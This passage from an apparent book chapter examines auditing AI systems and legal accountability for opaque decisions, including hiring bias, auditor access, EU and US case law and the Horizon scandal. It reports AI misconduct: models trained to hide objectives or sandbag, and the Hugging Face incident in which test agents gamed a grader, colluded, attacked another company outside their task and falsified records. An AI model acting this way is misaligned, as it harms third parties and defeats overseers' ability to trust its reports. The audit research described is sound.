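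Finding bias in a model still requires access to it. Kline and colleagues did not need permission to test employers, since anybody can apply for a job. They could also send invented applications to a company that screens with a model, but they would get only one reply per application, perhaps weeks later, and might not know whether a person or a model had decided. Gao and colleagues avoided these difficulties by testing models that anyone can rent, so they did not test the finished products that employers buy. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but otherwise an outsider often depends on the goodwill of the employer or the developer. The rejected applicant could apply again under a man's name, but she would not see either score, and she could learn very little from a single pair of replies.

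## Whether access to data and internals helps overseers find faults

Suppose the rejected applicant complains and a regulator sends an auditor. The developer lets her run test applications through the screening model but refuses to show her the weights, the training data or its internal test reports, which it calls trade secrets. Under the oversight claim, she has reason to insist only if this material would help her find faults she would otherwise miss. Researchers have begun to test this, often by hiding faults in models and asking auditors to find them.

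### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds two levels of access to the usual black-box and white-box. Grey-box access gives an auditor some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible word. Outside-the-box access gives an auditor material such as the model's training data, its documentation and the developer's own test results.

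An auditor with black-box access can prove that a fault exists by finding an input that triggers it, but she cannot rule out faults because she cannot try every possible input. With access to the weights, she can calculate which small changes to an input would move the output most, and use this to search for inputs that make the model fail. She can also train the model a little further, which sometimes brings back abilities the developer had tried to remove.

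White-box access also lets the auditor study what the model represents. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. If nobody can tell from the chatbot's internal numbers whether a user has called herself conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence of equal treatment than a set of test conversations. The auditor could look for the applicant's sex in the screening model in the same way, but if she found it, she would still have to show that it affected the score.

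An auditor can use the developer's records to decide where to look, starting, for example, with foreign degrees if an internal test showed that the model handled them badly. Records also give some protection against a developer that has learned which test cases auditors use and corrected the model's answers only to those cases.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of audit evidence, is more favourable to black-box tests. It treats them as the minimum for an informative audit, because they work on any kind of model and show directly how the system behaves. It leaves open when an auditor needs more than these tests.

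Developers worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work in a secure room at the developer's offices, as nuclear inspectors work on site, or run their analyses through an interface that never releases the weights. Such interfaces are hard to design because some results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. In practice, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports, outsiders often get only black-box access, and that only at the developer's discretion. The developer's staff do not see everything either. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that users and outside researchers often observe behaviour that never appeared in controlled tests.

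### Different faults need different access

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much access helps by training small networks as auditors. They varied how much of the audited model each network could see, how many queries it could make and its own size.

The first task was to estimate the gap between a model's average decisions for two groups. For the larger networks, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap depends only on outputs. The hiring audits that compared decisions under different names therefore probably lost little by ignoring the models' internals.

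Internals mattered much more when the developer was dishonest. In the second job, a developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. Goyal and colleagues measured how often their network rated a false response as more suspicious than an honest one, a test on which guessing would score 50%. When the network saw only the model's yes-or-no decisions, it scored about 50% however many queries it made. When it saw the model's raw score and all its internal layers, it averaged about 69%. Faking several layers of calculations that fit the input is harder than changing one answer, which a developer can do easily.

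The third job was to detect lies by four large language models. By the same measure, a network trained on 3,000 conversations without access to internals scored 90%. One trained on 100 conversations with access to a single internal layer scored 92%, and one with both the larger dataset and access to internals scored 98%. These networks were trained on models that had been instructed to lie. Auditors seldom know in advance what kind of deception to expect, and on other kinds of lies, even the networks with the most data and full access averaged only 67%. Additional training data sometimes made them worse.

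The first two experiments used small models and invented data, so the exact figures may not carry over to commercial systems. Still, the experiments suggest that an auditor who wants to compare men's and women's scores should ask for more test cases first, and one who doubts the developer's honesty should ask for access to the model's internals.

### Tracing a fault back to training

Once the auditor has found a fault, she will want to know which stage of training introduced it, because the teams and companies involved can blame each other. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, propose to settle such disputes by asking how the finished model would have behaved without one of the stages:

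effect of a stage = result from the actual model − result from the model without that stage

If the applicant would have scored 58 without the training on past hiring decisions, the effect of that stage is 41 − 58, or −17 points. Retraining the model once for each omitted stage would be expensive, so Zhang and colleagues estimate each effect from how the training steps changed the weights and how later steps carried those changes forward. They report that the method identified stages at which image classifiers and abusive-text detectors had learned to rely on misleading cues.

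This could weaken the excuse that too many people contributed for anyone to trace the cause. But the auditor would need a detailed training record, and the result would be an approximate account of the cause, not a finding of fault.

Tracing a fault to individual training examples is harder. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour in a small language model and tried to identify the examples that had taught it. One simple method ignored the behaviour and ranked training steps by the size of their gradients (roughly, how much each step changed the weights). It still did more than four times better than chance, and in two of three training runs it matched or beat the best method designed to find the behaviour's cause. An auditor could therefore mistake a large training step for one that caused the fault, and should be cautious about telling the applicant that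 particular past rejections caused hers.

### Searching for planted faults

For the 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and his colleagues trained a language model to seek high ratings from the automated scorers that developers use in training, even by exploiting the scorers' mistakes, and to conceal this aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the objective, using searches of the training data, tools that pick out concepts in the model's internals, and prompts designed to make the model reveal it. Goyal and colleagues note that the fourth team, which could only query the model, did not find it.

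This result supports the case for access, but only one team worked without it. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success does not show that they needed the weights. Marks and his colleagues had planted the objective partly through training documents that described it, and an auditor can find such documents with a keyword search.

A later exercise went worse for the auditors. The UK's AI Security Institute and its partners gave a team five models, some of which deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that the team classified one model correctly after examining behaviour and internals. When the team could also train the models, it got two right, about as many as it would have by tossing a coin. Before it could train the models, it wrongly accused all three that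 were not underperforming on purpose. Such errors are a serious risk if a company can lose its product over an accusation.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the exercise many times. They planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model to deny it gave 56 models. The agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

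With an ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful tool raised this to 58% without access to internals, by having another model write many varied texts for the audited model to continue. Tools that read or altered internals helped somewhat with the models that were easiest to audit, but on average they made the agent less successful when the more effective method had been used to train the model to deny its behaviour.

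Some of these failures came from the auditing agent. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing code that gave the answers the tests expected. A tool that reads internals found concepts related to programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues used one of Anthropic's smaller models as the agent, and a better investigator might have used the same evidence well. The best tool required control over the exact text the audited model received, which a public chat window doesn't offer.

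Planted faults can be easier to find than real ones in some ways and harder in others. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that brief extra training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, so a fault that developed gradually may be harder to find. Their agent also knew there was a fault to find. But the researchers had trained their models to hide the fault, while nobody trained the screening model to hide its treatment of career breaks. An auditor might find that treatment simply by comparing scores, if she thought to vary career breaks.

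### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and chains of thought, and on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents sent each other.

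Hugging Face could see from outside that someone had attacked it, and the transcripts gave investigators evidence of why. The agents were taking a test of hacking skills, and the test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its targets could not be broken into in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to deceive the program that marked the test. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

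METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the marking program worked. They had already found a way to produce the answers it would accept, but believed it would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not set up such a check. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway, because they thought it would help the group. Nobody could have learned from the damage at Hugging Face that the agents mistakenly expected their methods to be checked.

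The investigators found all this in logs and written reasoning, without analysing the weights. Written reasoning can leave out what influenced a model, but here the investigators could compare it with messages and actions across more than a thousand transcripts. An overseer could also use their findings to question people at OpenAI, for example about why the company gave agents impossible tasks and failed to keep them apart.

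The investigators' understanding improved as OpenAI gave them more data. They began with about 285 transcripts that the company had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set of nearly 1,200. They learned only on their third visit that a term they had taken for a phase of a project referred to an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work.

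The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it might have missed a skilful forgery.

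The investigators could not query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. Their agreement with the company also excluded examining how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards and internal inquiry were adequate. They could therefore describe what the agents were trying to do, but not why training had produced agents that would do it.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that the company removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions. An overseer with a legal right of entry would have less reason for this concern because it would not need an invitation.

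### People who see more and notice less

Access helps only if people can use what they see. In 2021 Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Some participants saw how the model calculated each price, while others saw only the result. Those who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its estimates, but did not follow them more closely. People who saw a model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

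These participants were not professional auditors, and they had only a short time with the model. The result therefore matters more for the recruiter, who also has little time for each case, than for a professional auditor. Rudin's readable models would still let an applicant check her own facts, but an employer cannot assume that a recruiter who sees the rules will catch errors.

Legislators often rely on a person to correct an algorithm's mistakes. In 2022 the legal and policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask of them. He argued that the policies can make matters worse, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who is supposed to correct it, and that official may then take the blame. Green wants agencies to show that their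 form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. An employer that uses an algorithm to score job applications could do this by slipping 50 applications with known scoring errors into its recruiters' normal work and counting how many of the errors they correct.

Explanations can also shift blame. Gabriel Lima and colleagues argued in 2022 that people may blame a system that explains itself and overlook its developers. They may also blame the person who receives the explanation. If the employer tells the applicant that she would have scored 63 without her career break, people may think she could have avoided the rejection, even though she didn't choose the rule. Lima and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

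### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that screen applicants with an automated tool to have an independent auditor compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. The law does not require access to the tool's internals. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate for the group selected most often. If the tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants that it uses the tool.

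Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and reported in 2024 that they had found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. An applicant who finds no report cannot know whether the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt or has ignored the law.

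The city did little to check whether companies complied. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

Even a published audit might not help the rejected applicant. The ratio would show that the tool selects fewer women, but not that it marks applicants down for career breaks or rejects some who are qualified. An auditor could discover both with black-box access and a good set of test applications, but the law does not require her to test for either.

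### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Both companies have since signed agreements, though on different terms.

Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic promised access comparable to an employee's and will itself pay for the work. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

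Anthropic's later agreement with METR avoids some of this difficulty, because Anthropic requires the evaluators to hold no shares in the company and take no funding from it. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, six METR employees will get access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment team, but they will not see user data, legal material or details of the models' architecture. METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic can ask it to black out only information in categories agreed beforehand.

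In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to examine whether models might secretly work against their developers. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will study the internals of OpenAI's models.

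The AI commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes these projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. They are short pilots, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they may talk to. None of the projects will check whether the company follows its own safety rules. The three dismissed employees also regard the agreements as a retreat from the promise.

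Apollo's terms give it some protection. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report any refusal to confirm.

Better access will not solve every problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that test results show much about a model outside the test settings. Karvonen and Marks found the same problem when they changed the instructions for models that screened résumés.

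## How courts and laws assign responsibility when a system cannot be explained

OpenAI and Anthropic can negotiate what outside evaluators see, but a court does not need a company's consent, so the rejected applicant might do better to sue. The law could make the employer or the developer disclose how the decision came about, or make them pay for the result whether or not anyone can explain it, and courts and legislatures have tried both.

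### Secret scores in two American courts

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge had a report with Loomis's scores from COMPAS, the secret tool that Rudin compared with three short rules. The judge refused him probation, citing his high risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score because the tool's owner would not reveal how it weighed his answers.

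The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The court reasoned that Loomis could check the facts that went into the score and that the sentence had other support, so the score was "not determinative" (quoted in Chesterman). It required later reports to carry a written warning that the method is secret and its accuracy limited. Judges who read the warning have a reason to doubt the score but cannot find out whether it is wrong.

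A federal judge in Texas was less accommodating a year later. Houston's school district rated its teachers with a program that used test results to estimate how much each had added to pupils' progress, and it could dismiss those with low scores. The program's owner, SAS, treated its equations and code as trade secrets, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores. The district also admitted that it could not correct one teacher's score without rerunning the analysis for everyone, which might change other teachers' scores.

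In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the judge let teachers take to trial their claim that dismissing them over scores they could not check denied them due process. He did not order SAS, the company that calculated the scores, to publish anything. He wrote that if secrecy made a dismissal impossible to contest, the district should stop dismissing people on that basis, and SAS could keep its secrets. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

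The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Loomis's judge had other grounds for the sentence, while a Houston teacher could lose her job because of the score. But the Houston decision came from a trial court before any trial, so other courts need not follow it. Both cases also concerned due process, a constitutional right against the state that a private employer does not owe the applicant. Even a city council might not owe it to her, because American courts usually protect a job that someone already holds, not one she hopes to get.

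Constantino (2025) reports in *Accountable AI* that a Dutch court found a government system called SyRI unlawful, partly because the government would not reveal how it worked. The system combined people's tax, housing, benefits and education records to flag those who might commit welfare fraud.

### What a refused customer must learn

In the European Union, people also have a right to an explanation from private companies. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had found her uncreditworthy. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result. The company sent her some information, which suggested that her credit was very good, and claimed the rest was a trade secret.

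In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main law on personal data, gives a person subject to an automated decision the right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A complicated formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The company must provide an explanation even if the system is complex. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

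An employer could satisfy this by running the model again without the applicant's career break. Pamuk would still find the explanation inadequate, and the ruling does not require the company to say why a factor should matter. But the word "actually" rules out an explanation that merely sounds sensible. Because Dun & Bradstreet's information conflicted with its credit check, the court said the company would have to explain any such difference.

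The customer may still be unable to tell whether an explanation is true. An expert advising the Viennese court wanted her to receive the formula, the value the company gave her on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check for consistency. The Court of Justice did not give her a general right to all this. Where a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to a regulator or court, which decides case by case how much the customer may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk. The company can therefore no longer decide alone what to withhold, but the customer depends on an official with the time and skill to examine the material.

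An Austrian court had ruled in her favour in October 2019, but more than five years later the Court of Justice was still deciding what that ruling entitled her to.

This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can count as such a decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. An employer that rejects everyone below a cut-off score would therefore find it hard to argue that a person made the decision. That argument would be stronger if recruiters looked at each file before confirming the model's choice, even for only ten seconds.

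Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fills part of this gap. If a high-risk AI system played a part in a decision that seriously affects someone, that person is entitled to a clear explanation of the system's part and of the decision's main elements, even if a human made the final choice. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published in the National Law Review in July 2026, reported that an amending law had moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The December 2027 date covers uses such as recruitment. Because Article 86 depends on the same high-risk classification, the applicant probably cannot rely on it before then.

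### When courts presume that the computer is right

Disclosure matters most when someone has to prove a computer wrong. In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. The sub-postmasters who ran the branches had to cover any shortfalls themselves. Faults in Horizon sometimes made it report shortfalls when no money was missing, and over roughly the next 15 years courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on its data. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself.

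Until 2000, a prosecutor in England who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament abolished this requirement because it seemed burdensome, and courts went back to presuming that a machine works unless there is evidence that it does not. In theory a sub-postmaster could rebut the presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence needed to do it. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked repeatedly for Horizon data before her trial in 2010. The trial went ahead without most of it, and she went to prison while pregnant.

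Horizon was conventional software, and Fujitsu's engineers kept a log of its known errors. The sub-postmasters obtained that log only in a civil case, which they won in 2019. Secrecy and a rule of evidence had harmed them, not anything particular to neural networks. The same rule could be harsher if applied to a neural network, because there might be no log of errors to find.

The presumption also mistakes a computer's general reliability for evidence about a disputed case. Suppose that 10,000 branches submit accounts every month and the system invents a shortfall in one account out of 1,000. That makes 120 false shortfalls a year. If sub-postmasters really steal money in 40 cases a year, the share of shortfalls that involve no theft is

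120 / (120 + 40) = 75%

These figures are invented, but they show how a system that gets 99.9% of accounts right could still be wrong about most of the people it incriminates.

The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions based on data from the Post Office's Horizon system in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024. Parliament did not change the presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence otherwise, and the Ministry of Justice did not ask for evidence on whether to reform it until January 2025.

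Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent the mistaken debt notices that Vredenburgh discusses, had a similar effect outside the criminal courts. Constantino points out that it left citizens to prove they had not been overpaid, and raised a debt against those who could not. The Federal Court ruled it unlawful in November 2019.

### When courts may presume that the product is defective

The European Union has now given some claimants a presumption in their favour. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software as a product. The claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. An opaque product makes the first and last of these difficult, so the Directive helps her in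 stages:

1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets, and it can require the company to present the material in a form that people can understand.
2. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
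3. If the product was defective and the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
4. She may have the evidence and still face excessive difficulty in proving her case, especially because of technical or scientific complexity. The court must then presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided she shows that what it is to presume is likely.
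5. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose a neural network controls an insulin pump and gives a patient an overdose. The manufacturer's disclosed logs show that the sensors were working, but no expert can say why the network chose that dose. The patient shows that the same pump has overdosed others in similar conditions and that nothing else explains her collapse. Under the fourth step, a court could find for her even though nobody has explained the network. Under the Directive's preamble, a court can accept that a claimant faces excessive difficulties even if she does not describe the AI system's particular characteristics.

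The manufacturer, meanwhile, has to rebut the presumption even though it may not understand the network either. It could therefore lose the case because of opacity, which protected the Post Office. Chambers' *Defective by design* describes the second step as a strong incentive to cooperate. How much the fourth helps will depend on what national courts mean by "likely", and a claimant who has no record of similar failures to cite might not meet even that standard.

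According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This answers Matthias's argument, at least as far as money is concerned, but it does not make anyone blameworthy. A narrow form of his excuse remains, because a manufacturer can escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove that defence.

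According to Mondaq's *Radical changes to Europe's product liability rules adopted*, the new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write them into national law by the same date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. The deadline matters because claimants generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. A patient in a country that misses it would have to ask a court to interpret the existing law more broadly, or sue the state for its delay.

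The Directive does not help the rejected applicant, because it covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and loss of data. Its preamble states that discrimination and purely financial loss are not by themselves grounds for a claim. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have eased the burden of proof in a wider range of claims, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

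### Holding a company to what its software said

Sometimes a claimant needs no special rule. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. He did, but the airline refused the claim because its policy, set out on another page of the same website, did not allow claims after travel.

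In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars.

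Moffatt won without anyone explaining why the chatbot had given the wrong answer. He had a screenshot of its advice, the correct policy was public, and he could show what the mistake had cost him. The case shows that a court can sometimes find a lack of care without examining a model's internals, as Kroll would expect. Because the finding was one of negligence, it does not establish that companies are liable without fault. The rejected applicant is worse off than Moffatt, since she has no screenshot of the 41 and no published rule that contradicts it.

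### Mobley v. Workday

The largest American test of AI in hiring is a lawsuit that Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, filed in 2023 against the software supplier Workday. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's software, and all of them turned him down. Financial Express' *'Job application rejected at 1:30 AM'* reports that one rejection came in the middle of a weekend night, which made him suspect that no person had read his application.

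Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let him proceed on disparate impact. Under this doctrine, a practice that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful even without intent, unless the defendant can justify it. Workday insists that its customers, the employers, make the decisions, but she accepted that it might be liable as their "agent". In May 2025 she provisionally allowed people aged 40 or over to join an age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so.

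Disparate impact looks well suited to opaque systems. The applicants do not have to prove what anybody intended or follow the network's calculations. They have to show that it disadvantages a group, which an examiner can do by comparing outcomes. But they need the outcomes, and an order of May 2026 made these harder to get. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, describe three parts of it:

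- Workday could withhold the data from its own bias tests. Its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so lawyer-client confidentiality protected them. Workday had told customers that it tests for bias, but mentioning the tests did not oblige it to reveal them.
- Workday did not have to produce its customers' records of applicants, because it had no legal right to demand them from the customers. Some customers had meanwhile told the applicants to get the records from Workday.
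- Workday did have to produce documents about its own workforce that it had prepared for federal agencies, since it uses the same tools to hire its own staff.

Maatman and colleagues, who write for corporate clients, advise companies to run bias tests under the direction of lawyers so that the results stay confidential. The advice is sensible for a defendant, but if companies follow it, the people a model rejects may find that the best evidence of its bias is the hardest to obtain.

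On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to stop the applicants from suing as a group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000, and that the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data they had obtained did not include it. It also says applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This last argument is weak evidence about bias, because rejected people receive a refusal or nothing wherever they apply. Testing for bias requires comparing how often each group gets through, and the filings do not include the number of applicants the software rejected.

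The applicants are partly to blame for the missing evidence. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Judge Lin noted that their lawyers had received a list of Workday's customers in October 2025 and by January had not formally demanded documents from any of them. Still, an applicant cannot know from a rejection whether a model scored her, and Workday now relies on the lack of proof that one did. The judge will hear both sides on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

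Employers may be able to defeat discrimination claims without the court deciding whether they used AI, as in two recent decisions discussed in *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026).

### Whether money is enough

The applicant's remedies depend on where she lives. In the European Union, she can ask the employer to explain the automated rejection, learn that her career break lowered her score by 22 points, and contest the decision before a person. If the employer calls its method a trade secret, a regulator can examine it for her. This might get her an interview, but she has no claim under the Product Liability Directive.

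In the United States she has no general right to learn why a private employer turned her down. She could claim that marking down career breaks excludes more women than men, and the employer would then have to show that the practice is related to the job. If it could not, a court could award her lost pay. A man with the same career break and the same score would have no such claim, however qualified. She would not have to explain how the model works, but she would first have to find out that career breaks mattered, which the letter does not mention, and then obtain the records of hundreds of other applicants so that someone could inspect the model's results.

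The law could spare her this by making employers compensate any applicant who met the advertised requirements but got no interview. That would give employers a reason to choose better models, but it might also lead them to advertise stricter requirements, and some would treat the payments as a cost of recruitment.

Compensation would probably not satisfy the applicant either, because Kiener thinks the employer owes her an answer. Money was almost a full remedy for Moffatt, because he had lost money and already knew what had gone wrong. Reasons would be more useful to the applicant. If other employers use the same model, she will keep losing interviews over her career break until someone tells her it is the cause, even if one employer compensates her.

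In December 2019 the Post Office agreed to pay 555 sub-postmasters £57.75 million, most of which went on the costs of the case. Some of them had repaid shortfalls that never existed, and others had lost their homes or gone to prison. They kept pressing for better compensation, but they also saw an explanation as part of the remedy and demanded a public inquiry into who had known about Horizon's faults and when.
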